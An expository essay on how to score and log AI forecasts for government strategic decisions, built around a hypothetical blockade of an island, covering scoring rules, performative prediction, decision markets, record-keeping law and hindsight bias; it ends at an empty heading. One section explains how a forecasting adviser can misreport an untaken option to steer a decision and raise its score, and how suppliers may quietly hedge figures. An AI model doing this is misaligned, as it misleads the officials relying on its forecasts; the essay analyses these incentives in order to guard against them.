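A supplier can also choose steps that make its product look better. If the blockade happens, the 2% forecast has a Brier score of 0.96. Splitting it into the three steps and averaging their scores gives 0.52, although the forecast is no better. Adding seven safe predictions at 99%, such as that the island's government will survive the month, lowers the average to 0.16 if they all come true. Adding up log scores instead prevents this. The three steps total −3.91, the same as the single forecast, and the seven safe predictions change the total by only 0.07.

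No scoring rule helps if the supplier hides the disagreement in a step nobody can observe. An adviser that gave 50% for mobilisation, 5% for the decision and 80% for the blockade would still forecast 2% overall, and it would match its rival on mobilisation, the one early step everyone can see. The rival or the examiner should therefore help choose the steps, and all parties should record them before the crisis begins.

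## When acting on the advice changes the event

Forecasts are harder to score when they affect the event, and governments seek strategic forecasts in order to act on them. Suppose an adviser says in each of 100 disputes that there is a 60% chance of a blockade unless the government sends a fleet. The government always sends one, which cuts the chance to 10%, and about ten blockades follow. An examiner who treats these as plain 60% forecasts will conclude that the adviser exaggerates the danger sixfold, even if every forecast was exactly right, because each blockade the fleet prevented looks like a false alarm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out the same difficulty in medicine, where doctors predict an illness in order to prevent it.

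### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, includes both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an everyday example of each. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and congest it. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this effect made economic forecasting impossible, because any authoritative forecast would change what people did.

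In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it. Let R(q) be the chance of an event once a forecaster has announced the probability q. The forecast is right if R(q) = q. If small changes in q cause only small changes in R(q), at least one correct forecast must exist, because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side has to meet the diagonal.

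If a minister acts only when a forecast passes a threshold, there may be no accurate forecast to give. Suppose the chance of a blockade is 20% without a fleet and 1% with one, and the minister sends the fleet whenever the forecast is above 3.3%. If the forecast is 3.3% or lower, the fleet stays in port and the true chance is 20%. If it is higher, the fleet sails and the true chance is 1%, so no forecast can match the true chance.

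*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can stay calibrated even when its forecasts influence the event, by choosing them partly at random. Here the adviser could say 3.4% seven times in eight and 3.2% the rest of the time. Blockades would follow in about 3.4% of disputes, and an examiner who put both figures in one bin would judge the adviser calibrated. But the adviser's random choice between the two figures would in effect decide whether the fleet sailed.

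Perdomo also shows that a perfectly calibrated forecast can be as inaccurate as the worst forecast available. Suppose that announcing a 50% chance of a blockade leaves the island's allies divided, so the chance really is 50%, while announcing 2% calms everyone, so the chance really is 2%. Both forecasts are calibrated, but their expected Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.02. Rewarding accuracy would favour the 2% forecast, but it would equally favour a 98% forecast that panicked the allies into provoking a blockade.

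Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that proper scoring rules reward forecasters for making events more predictable, since predictable events earn them better scores. Even if nobody intends it, ministries that keep renewing contracts with their best-scoring suppliers may end up with advisers whose advice happens to lead to predictable outcomes.

### What will happen and what would happen

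A forecast of what will happen includes a guess about what the government will do. Suppose the adviser estimates a 60% chance of a blockade if the fleet stays in port, a 10% chance if it sails, and a 90% chance that it sails. The adviser's overall forecast of a blockade is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60%, or 15%. A minister who takes the 15% to be the risk of keeping the fleet in port will underestimate that risk by a factor of four. The minister needs a separate conditional forecast for each action.

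Now suppose a rival adviser gives a 10% chance of a blockade whether or not the government sends the fleet, which implies that the fleet makes no difference. The government sends the fleet, and no blockade follows.

| What happens | Adviser | Rival | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet sails, no blockade | 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 |
| Fleet sails, blockade | 10% | 10% | 1 to 1 |
| Fleet stays, no blockade | 40% | 90% | 2.25 to 1 for the rival |
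| Fleet stays, blockade | 60% | 10% | 6 to 1 for the adviser |

Both forecasters gave the actual outcome a 90% probability, so the outcome is no evidence about which of them was right about the fleet's effect. A blockade would have been no more informative. The outcome equally supports the minister who may say that the fleet kept the peace and a critic who may call it a waste of fuel. A hundred more disputes handled in the same way would not help settle the question.

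A sensible government will still keep handling them the same way. Suppose a blockade does 30 units of damage and sending the fleet costs 1. Sending it then yields an expected net gain of 14 units if the adviser's figures are right and a net loss of 1 if the rival's are. The minister should therefore send the fleet unless at least 93% sure that the rival is right, and so may never find out whether it works.

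### Conditional forecasts are not causal ones

Even an accurate pair of conditional forecasts may not show the fleet's effect, because governments tend to send fleets where the danger is already high. Suppose that 20 of 100 disputes are tense and 80 are calm. Sending a fleet halves the risk of a blockade in both kinds, from 50% to 25% in the tense disputes and from 2% to 1% in the calm ones. The government sends one to 18 of the tense disputes and 8 of the calm ones. Blockades will then follow in about 18% of the disputes with a fleet and 3% of those without. An adviser that gave those figures would be perfectly calibrated, but a minister who read them as cause and effect would conclude that a fleet makes a blockade about five times as likely.

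In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Claude Opus 5 gave a 62% chance of an AI-caused disaster costing over $1 billion if US legislators paused the training of the most advanced AI models before the end of 2026, and 8% if they did not. In its reasoning, a pause was unlikely (a 1.5% chance), so if one did pass, some shock had probably forced it through. The higher figure was therefore not an estimate of harm caused by the pause.

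Because acting on advice can change the event, FutureSearch tells its forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker and to forecast the outcome under each option. The company says the method needs four conditions: a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. Sending a fleet fits these conditions poorly, since a cabinet usually decides and can call the ships back. FutureSearch judges the method by reading the forecaster's reasoning, which does not test whether the forecasts are accurate.

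Alexander describes another approach, building a causal forecast from many conditional ones. In the example above, asking separately about tense and calm disputes would show that the fleet halves the risk in each. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask a person about but easy to put to an AI system. The method still fails if the variables leave out something important, such as a secret report that made the government send the fleet. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander says there are no studies of how well it works.

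### Paying for honest forecasts about every option

When a decision-maker uses forecasts to choose between options, even a proper scoring rule can reward lying. Othman and Sandholm proved this in 2010, and Hudson explains it with an example of theirs, adapted here to ships. Suppose the adviser believes that the chance of a blockade is 90% if the fleet stays and 40% if it sails, and that the minister will pick whichever option has the lower figure. If the adviser is honest, the fleet sails and the expected log score is −0.67. If it claims that sailing would raise the chance to 95%, the fleet stays and the adviser is scored only on its honest 90%, for an expected −0.33. The lie improves the expected score but more than doubles the chance of a blockade, and nobody can test the false forecast because the fleet never sails.

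Markets have the same flaw. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on the result of each option and the organiser cancels the bets on options that nobody takes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only a third. If she corrects the solar price, the company invests in wind. Her solar bet is then cancelled, and she earns nothing on wind because she hasn't improved its price. If she also claims that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar, and she can expect a reward for her correction.

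Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can reward honest forecasts for every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. There are rare exceptions when the market has a single expert. If two experts disagree only about an option that the decision-maker will never take, any given report earns them both the same expected score, so no scoring rule can give each of them a reason to report their own belief.

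If every option has some chance of being chosen, the examiner can fix this by dividing each score by the probability of the option chosen. Suppose the minister sends the fleet with probability 99% and keeps it in port with probability 1%. If the fleet stays in port, the score for the no-fleet forecast is multiplied by 100. The adviser's average score is then the same as if the examiner could score both forecasts every time. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the ones less likely to be marked carry more weight.

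With the adviser's earlier figures of 60% and 10%, the expected loss from this lottery is only 0.14 units per dispute. But when the lottery selected no fleet, the minister would have to leave the island exposed, at an expected loss of 14 units, just to keep the forecaster honest. Hudson notes that people often can't commit to choosing a bad enough option at random. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) finds that forecasters must also trust that every option has a chance of being chosen, though they need not know the exact probabilities. Even with that trust, the no-fleet forecast would be tested only about once in 100 disputes, and that one score would far outweigh the others. A lottery is more realistic when the options are nearly equal in value, such as two patrol routes.

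Hudson's own solution is to score two advisers against each other, so that each receives its own score minus the other's. Steering the minister towards a predictable option then gains nothing, because it raises both scores equally. Suppose the first adviser repeats the lie that the fleet would raise the risk to 95%, while the second honestly says 40%. If the minister acts on the lower risk forecast for each option, the fleet sails, and the liar's expected score is 1.14 nats below the other adviser's. Training on this kind of score reduced manipulation in a toy environment. However, the main proofs assume that both advisers know the true probabilities, and real advisers don't. The method also can't settle the disagreement over whether the fleet works, because two advisers that both say 10% with a fleet will always tie once it sails.

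Chen and colleagues also consider asking one expert for a recommendation and paying the expert according to how well things turn out. This needs no lottery, but the minister must put a value on every outcome and no longer gets the separate probabilities.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) deals with a narrower conflict of interest. In its example, a weather forecaster advises a mayor on whether to hold a ceremony outdoors, and the forecaster's relative owns the indoor venue. Boutilier proposes adjusting the forecaster's pay to cancel out that stake, which works only if the mayor knows roughly how large the stake is. A ministry would have the same problem with a supplier that also sold software to the fleet.

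Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, argues that advice should influence the decision but not the official answer used to grade the advice. An adviser could influence that answer if it also wrote the incident summary that officials use to decide whether a blockade has taken place. If a report can shift the probability of the official answer by ε, and the score can vary by L, the advantage of honesty shrinks by at most 2Lε. An adviser that believes an event has a 20% chance gains only 0.032 in expected Brier score by reporting 20% instead of 2%. In the worst case, being able to shift the probability of the official answer by 1.6 percentage points would eliminate that gain.

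### How well AI systems answer conditional questions

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did worse on conditional questions, and those systems did not seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts he consulted would not guess whether today's systems are better or worse at such questions than an average smart person.

Until the institute's new benchmark appears, the best direct evidence comes from its Freeciv simulations. Lee and colleagues tried two changes to saved games, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. They then checked whether telling a model about the change brought its forecast closer to what happened in the altered game. On average it did, for all nine models and both changes, with gains of 0.013 to 0.062. This is a weak test, because the comparison forecast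 ignored the change.

A further check, on Claude Opus 4.5 alone, was less reassuring. Adding a condition that changed nothing left its Brier score almost the same (0.165 against 0.169), but using the real change of government as the condition worsened it to 0.360. The model was therefore responding to the condition's content and not just to the word "if", but this does not show that it responded well. Lee and colleagues describe the exercise as a demonstration.

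*No Note Is an Island* (2026) sets out a way to grade such forecasts on real events. Language models and 12 people predicted how five policy changes would affect a crowdsourced fact-checking system on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The researchers used earlier data to estimate what would have happened without each policy, and counted a difference of more than 20% from that estimate as an effect. The 40 questions come from only five policies, and each grade depends on how accurate the estimate is. A ministry would find the method hard to copy for a single blockade, because it would have no earlier trend to extend, as the researchers had with daily activity on the site.

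AI systems already produce conditional forecasts for public use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a weekly dashboard, includes AI models' estimates of how catastrophic risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

### What an examiner can still score

The simplest remedy is to score only the forecast for the action that the government took. In the 100 disputes at the start, the examiner should compare the ten blockades with the adviser's 10% forecast. The two match, so the low number of blockades is not evidence that the adviser raised false alarms. These disputes do not test the 60% forecast for doing nothing, so an adviser could always exaggerate that danger without lowering its score. Disputes in which ministers ignored the warning do test the 60%, but ministers may ignore warnings mainly when they have other reasons to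 think the danger is low.

Scoring forecasts of events that come before the decision can reveal more. Suppose the minister waits to see whether the state mobilises before sending the fleet, and both forecasters think a blockade impossible without mobilisation. The adviser gives mobilisation a 75% chance, and a blockade after it 13% if the fleet sails. The rival gives 25% and 40%. Both therefore put the overall chance of a blockade at about 10%, so the final outcome alone can't separate them. But suppose the state mobilises, the fleet sails and no blockade follows. The adviser gave that sequence 65% and the rival 15%, so the evidence favours the adviser by 4.3 to 1. Most of this evidence concerns the danger before the fleet sailed. A third forecaster who also gave mobilisation 75%, but thought the state was bluffing and gave a blockade 13% with or without the fleet, would score as well as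 the adviser.

An examiner can also use forecasts that the adviser recorded but decision-makers never saw. Such forecasts, which Grunberg and Modigliani called private predictions, cannot change the event. A ministry could run a new adviser this way for a year before giving ministers access, and use ordinary scoring methods on its forecasts of what will happen. This does not remove the problem that fleets go where the danger is high. The ministry would also find it hard to defend keeping a 60% warning of a blockade in a sealed file if the blockade then happened. It can avoid that risk by using disputes in which its government has no means of intervening.

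For minor disputes, a ministry could choose at random which forecasts its officials see. This would test whether seeing the forecasts helps prevent blockades, without the ministry having to deploy the fleet at random. But if seeing them cut the rate of blockades from 4% to 2% of disputes, the trial would need about 1,100 disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

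## What has to be recorded before the event

Someone who tries to grade the 2% forecast after the blockade may find that the supplier has replaced the model, that news sites have rewritten the pages it read, and that officials disagree about what counts as a blockade. Scores, comparisons with a rival and checks on assumptions all depend on facts that somebody has to collect on the day of the forecast. A complete log entry for the running case, with invented details, might look like this:

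| Field | Entry | What it allows an examiner to do |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2%, if the fleet stays in port | Calculate a score |
| Question | Will the state blockade the island between 1 March and 29 May? "Yes" if its forces turn back at least ten merchant ships within any seven days, according to two named ship-tracking services | Decide whether the event happened |
| Steps | Mobilisation, 20%; a warning to merchant ships after mobilisation, 25%; a blockade after the warning, 40% | Find the assumption that failed |
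| Rival forecast | 20%, from a team that had not seen the adviser's figure | Calculate a likelihood ratio |
| System | Supplier, model version, settings, search software, full prompt | Match the forecast to a track record, or run it again |
| Documents | Saved copies of the 212 documents the adviser retrieved | Separate missing information from poor reasoning |
| Runs | Twenty, of which sixteen gave 2% and four gave 9%; the reported figure is the median | See how stable the figure was |
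| Revisions | 10% on 4 April, after the state mobilised | Look for predictable drift |
| Readers and decision | The minister read the forecast on 2 March and kept the fleet in port. On 5 April he judged that it could no longer arrive in time | Choose which conditional forecast to score |

The settlement criteria need the most care. Pfaff observes that people may still dispute an assessment of an enemy's intentions after the events it concerned. Officials could argue for years about whether the state meant to cut off the island, but they can count the ships that turned back. Even the word "blockade" is ambiguous. In 1962 the Kennedy administration called its naval blockade of Cuba a "quarantine", so a question about whether the United States would declare a blockade would have been settled as "no" while American warships were intercepting ships. The log should also name the person who will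 settle the question, preferably someone who has not seen the forecasts, and a substitute source in case a ship-tracking service shuts down.

### Words and numbers

In 1951 the CIA's office of national estimates warned of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, who later ran the office, asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. No attack came, an outcome four times as likely under a 20% forecast as under an 80% one, but nobody could score the estimate because it contained neither number.

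In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent argued that an estimate needs a qualifier that conveys the odds. If an analyst is 90% sure that an aerial photograph shows a military airfield, the wording should tell readers that the figure is not 100%. But readers don't all attach the same odds to a word. In a CIA survey, *Def of Estimative Expressions*, the most common reading of "highly likely" was 90% among analysts and 80% among policymakers. *ICs Struggle to Express* recounts that in January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages as an alternative in two of its main product lines.

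US and British intelligence agencies now express probability in words tied to numerical ranges. The American scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called ICD 203, a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees the US agencies. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). Defence Intelligence developed the original Yardstick in the early 2000s, according to the UK government.

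| US term | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
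| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

These scales prevent the confusion of 1951, but they are too coarse for rare events. The adviser's 2% becomes "almost no chance" in Washington and a "remote chance" in London. Both bands contain the 3.3% at which sending the fleet becomes worthwhile, so the minister cannot tell from either phrase whether to send it. The rival's 20% falls on the border between two American terms. Suppose the adviser had written only "almost no chance" and the rival only "very unlikely". The blockade would favour neither of them if both meant 5%, but it would favour the rival by 20 to 1 if the adviser meant 1% and the rival meant 20%.

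PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% can look more precise than it is. That is a reasonable concern about briefings, but it does not justify leaving the number out of the log. A minister's briefing can use the phrase "remote chance" while the log records the 2% estimate for the examiner.

Both countries also ask analysts to state how firm the basis for a judgement is, separately from how likely the event is. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on their information, their methods and how complex and volatile the situation is. The rating is partly meant to show how easily a judgement might change. If the log includes revisions, an examiner can test this by checking whether low-confidence forecasts changed more than high-confidence ones, as they should.

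### Which system made the forecast

A supplier can change a model without changing the product's name. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested GPT-4 on telling prime numbers from composite ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. Anyone who had recorded only "GPT-4" would have treated the two versions as the same system. Updates could become far more frequent in strategic warning. Balakrishnan and colleagues propose a family of warning models that developers review, retrain and reweight overnight, over several cycles and with a person checking. If this went on throughout the 90-day window, the model that revised a forecast in April would differ from the one that made it in March.

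Many suppliers offer dated versions that they promise not to change, and a ministry should use one of these if it can. Suppliers eventually retire these versions too, and then nobody outside the company can run them, even with the version number. A ministry that uses an open-weight model can keep its own copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte and fits on an ordinary drive. Keeping the software and chips to run it ten years later is harder.

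The log should also include the version and settings of the search software, any floor or correction that the supplier applies to the probabilities, and the exact prompt, including anything the official said earlier in the conversation, since even an idle remark can affect a model's answers. If the supplier has added hidden instructions that it regards as a trade secret, it could deposit them with an outside body that the examiner can consult later.

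The record should include saved copies of documents rather than just links, because pages and search rankings change. The examiner can then check whether the adviser had, for example, a report of warships leaving port. If it did, it misjudged the evidence. Otherwise, the search failed or the report did not exist yet. The record should also list pages that the search returned but the model never opened.

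If the model and its documents are preserved, the examiner can also remove one report, rerun the forecast and see whether the 2% changes. This experiment avoids the leakage that affects most backtests.

### Every run and every forecast

A language model can give different probabilities when asked the same question twice, because it usually generates text partly at random. The answers can still differ with that randomness turned off, because small rounding differences can depend on what else the server is processing. A single answer may be unrepresentative, so the ministry should run the forecast many times.

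It also has to decide beforehand how to combine the answers. In the log entry, sixteen runs gave 2% and four gave 9%. The median is 2%, but the mean is (16 × 2% + 4 × 9%)/20, or 3.4%, which is just above the threshold for sending the fleet. An official who chose between the median and the mean after seeing the runs would in effect be deciding whether to send it.

An official can also keep asking until the adviser gives the answer they want. If a fifth of runs give 9%, an official who wants the fleet to sail has an 89% chance of getting at least one such answer in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰) and can put it in the minister's briefing. After the blockade, the same official could cite the 9% as proof that the adviser had foreseen it. The remedy is to make officials use the adviser through software that saves each answer before displaying it, so that the record doesn't depend on them to report the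 answers they discarded.

Missing forecasts can also distort the record. Suppose an adviser gives a 2% chance of a blockade in each of 200 disputes, and blockades follow in 12 of them, or 6%. If the supplier loses the forecasts for eight of those 12, the remaining record shows 4 blockades in 192 disputes, or about 2%, and the adviser looks well calibrated. A careless ministry can cause the opposite error. Suppose the adviser is well calibrated and blockades follow in 4 of the 200 disputes, but the ministry keeps only the forecasts about disputes that later became crises. If there were 40 of those, including all 4 blockades, the blockade rate in the archive is 10%, and the adviser appears to understate the danger fivefold.

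Dull forecasts have to be recorded because they make up most of the denominator. Forecasts that nobody used are at least as valuable, since they cannot have changed the event. Numbering every forecast automatically when the system produces it makes missing ones easy to spot. A test run or a badly worded question should keep its number, and before the outcome is known, the ministry should add a note explaining why it does not count.

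### Proving the date of a secret forecast

Publishing a forecast proves when it existed, but a ministry can't publish its estimate that a neighbour is about to blockade an island. Scientists once had a similar problem with discoveries they were not ready to announce. In 1610 Galileo sent colleagues a jumble of letters that hid a sentence about Saturn. Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters, imperfectly, into a sentence about two moons of Mars. An anagram can have more than one solution, so it is weak evidence of what its author meant.

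Modern cryptographic commitments largely avoid this problem. The ministry runs the forecast through a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one digit of the forecast produces a completely different string, and nobody has published a way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The ministry publishes the string and keeps the file secret. Later it shows the file to an examiner, who hashes it and checks that the strings match.

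A hash on its own can give the forecast away. An outsider who guessed the standard wording could hash it with every probability from 0.1% to 99.9% and see which result matched, which would take a computer less than a second. The ministry prevents this by adding a long random number, r, to the message, m, before hashing them together:

c = H(r, m).

It publishes c and keeps both r and m. Without r, the outsider has nothing useful to try.

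To establish the date, an independent time-stamping service can sign the hash together with the time it arrived, or the ministry can print the hash in a newspaper. A forecast that has to stay secret for decades needs a new time-stamp made with a newer method before anyone breaks the old one.

A time-stamp proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only one. A supplier could commit to five files giving 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, then open whichever looks best after the event. The ministry can prevent this by registering a single log in advance and including the hash of each entry in the next. Removing or altering an entry then breaks every later link. At the end of the year, an examiner with the right security clearance opens the whole log.

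The ministry can publish one hash a day instead of one for each forecast, since a sudden burst of hashes might reveal a crisis. It hashes the day's entries in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single hash is left. With 1,024 entries, proving that one forecast was among them takes only ten other hashes and reveals nothing about the remaining forecasts. If the ministry publishes at the same hour every day, including quiet days, it hides how many forecasts it made.

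None of this shows that a forecast was honest or that its documents were genuine. A commitment protects the log only from changes made after the time-stamp, so the software should create the commitment within minutes.

### What the rules require now

The intelligence standards cover much of the field list, though they were written for human analysts. ICD 203 directs analysts to describe their sources, state the assumptions that matter, consider alternatives, name signs that would change their judgement and explain any change from earlier assessments. PHIA's Common Analytical Standards (2025) add that judgements should be testable, with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, and that analysts should keep a fully referenced version for audit.

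The EU AI Act's *Article 12* contains the most explicit legal duty to keep AI logs. It requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system and support monitoring of its use. Suppliers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Each duty covers only the logs that party controls, so the ministry may hold the prompt while the supplier holds the model version. Six months is long enough to cover a 90-day forecast and a review soon afterwards, but a ministry that faces two disputes a year would have logs for only about one dispute at a time.

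| Field | ODNI | PHIA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Word with a range | Word with a range | Not specified |
| Deadline and settlement criteria | Timing, but no settlement criteria | Timeframe, but no settlement criteria | Not specified |
| Steps | Assumptions and warning signs, without probabilities | Assumptions and warning signs, without probabilities | Not specified |
| Rival forecast | Alternative hypotheses and differences between agencies | Alternative hypotheses and differences between agencies | Not specified |
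| System | Description of methods | Methods used | Events that help identify substantial changes |
| Documents | Description of sources | Fully referenced version | Matched input data, for certain biometric systems only |
| Repeated runs | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Revisions | Explanation of changes | Explanation of changes | Not specified |
| Readers and decision | Not specified | Not specified | People who verified a result, for certain biometric systems only |
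| How long to keep it | Not specified | No fixed period | At least six months |

The intelligence standards also have a gap that the table doesn't show. They govern finished analysis, but Balakrishnan and colleagues would have analysts treat the outputs of warning models as data points. A report could therefore meet every standard even if someone had deleted the twenty model runs behind its "remote chance". The same paper recommends a "system card" listing each model's limitations and assumptions. This would help to fill the system field, but it wouldn't show how the model reached a particular forecast.

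The EU's duties do not apply yet. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law has been in force since 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others, including the planned standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, were still in development.

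Even in 2028, the duties will not apply to the adviser in the running case. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* explains that the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. If a supplier sells one system to both ministries and shipping companies, the Act covers the system, but a ministry's use of it for national security stays exempt. The logging duty probably would not apply to the shipping company's use either, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, not forecasts of war. A post on Verfassungsblog warns that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice, so the status of some government systems may be uncertain.

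Logs that satisfy Article 12 could still omit the human side of a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In the blockade case, such logs might include the 2% and all twenty runs but not show that the minister saw only the words "remote chance".

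The White House changed American policy on AI in national security in June 2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced NSM-25, a Biden-era memorandum that the White House called outdated and burdensome in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). NSM-25 came with a framework of minimum risk-management practices for agencies. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum provides no such framework for protecting rights.

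The new policy may nevertheless make it easier to know which model gave a forecast. According to Chen (2026), in *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*, companies need prior approval to alter AI models that the military uses. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that companies may not disable systems the forces depend on. These rules should reduce silent updates and sudden retirements. But an agency that approves an update may fail to keep the old version, and then nobody can repeat the forecast.

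General records law fills some of the remaining gaps. The US Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve adequate documentation of their decisions, and they may destroy records only under schedules approved by the US National Archives. Under Britain's Public Records Act, departments transfer selected records to the UK National Archives, normally after 20 years. A record of the minister's decision to keep the fleet in port would probably survive under either law. The search results and discarded runs are less likely to survive, because an agency could class them as temporary working material. A ministry that wants a usable log will have to write its own rule and include the supplier's obligations in the contract.

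### The costs of keeping a log

A complete log would be a valuable target for foreign spies. It would reveal which disputes worry the ministry, which sources it reads and how high the risk must be before the fleet sails. A state that knew the adviser was watching for mobilisation could leave its reservists at home and send coastguard vessels instead. Limiting access and storing the documents separately from the forecasts both help, but an examiner must eventually be able to open the forecasts to judge calibration.

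Disclosure is also risky for the officials. A newspaper that obtained the log after the blockade would print the 2% forecast and leave out the other 199 disputes. Ministers who foresee this may avoid asking the question, or ask it on an unlogged private account. A rule that results be released only in batches, after enough forecasts have settled, would make the record less useful to someone looking for a single embarrassing number.

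People who expect to be graded may also hedge. Suppose an analyst agrees with the adviser's 2% but passes on 10%, so that nobody can accuse her of missing a blockade. If 2% is right, this worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0064, but the minister now sends the fleet, spending 1 unit to save an expected 0.6. Suppliers are tempted to hedge too, because one famous miss could lose them more business than a slightly worse average score. They can do so by quietly raising the minimum probability their adviser will give. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong, but such an instruction does little to prevent hedging if careers depend on single cases.

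To make this kind of hedging easier to catch, the log should keep the adviser's original figure beside any figure that staff put in its place, so that an examiner can score both. If the hedging happens inside the supplier's system, an examiner can detect it only from the outcomes. Over 50 independent forecasts of 10%, the chance of seeing one event or none is about 3% if the forecasts are well calibrated, but about 74% if the true risk is 2% each time.

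## What intelligence post-mortems and audits teach

If the blockade takes the government by surprise, somebody will probably hold a post-mortem, a review of what went wrong after an apparent failure. An audit grades all the forecasts from a source over a period, including the ones that nobody complained about. Intelligence agencies have held many post-mortems and very few audits. Most agencies do not track the accuracy of their own forecasts, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). Post-mortems are harder to do well, even with a complete log, because the reviewers know what happened.

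### How knowing the outcome distorts a review

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was after learning that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students in Israel read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Twenty students who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average. Another twenty, who had read that the British won, put it at 57%. Groups who read that the Gurkhas had won, or that the war had ended in stalemate, gave higher probabilities to those outcomes instead. Across four such stories, reporting an outcome raised its judged probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

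Telling students to answer as if they did not know the outcome barely helped: they still overshot by 9.2 points. Those asked to guess what uninformed students would have said overshot by 8.7 points. A review panel faces this second task when it asks what the minister should have seen coming. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts students thought important. Those told the British had won rated the officers' slowly learned caution as the most relevant fact in the account, while those told the Gurkhas had won thought it mattered much less. Similarly, a February report of coastguard exercises might look decisive to someone reading it after the blockade.

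On average, reporting an outcome roughly doubled its odds. Doubling the odds of a 2% forecast gives 3.9%, which is above the 3.3% at which the fleet should sail. A reviewer who would have agreed in March that the ships should stay in port could therefore sincerely believe in June that the evidence had always justified sending them. (The students' starting probabilities were between 6% and 44%, so applying the result to 2% is an extrapolation, but Fischhoff found that less likely outcomes had a larger effect.)

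The size of hindsight bias is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks replications, lists one success from 2021, part of which had 890 participants, and two failures from 2024 and 2025. Logging probabilities before the event guards against the bias even if its exact size is unknown, because a logged probability doesn't change when people learn the outcome.

Outcome bias is a separate error, in which people judge a decision by its result even when they know the odds the decision-maker faced. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but had an 8% chance of killing him. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. The risk was 8% in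 both versions, so the death was not evidence that the decision was worse. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the same effect.

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is sometimes fair evidence of a bad decision. If reviewers don't know what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is a reason to suspect that the decision-maker ignored a warning. This reason weakens as the records improve. Reviewers who have the 2% estimate, the saved documents and the minister's reasons have little excuse for inferring carelessness from the blockade itself.

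### The forecaster's dilemma

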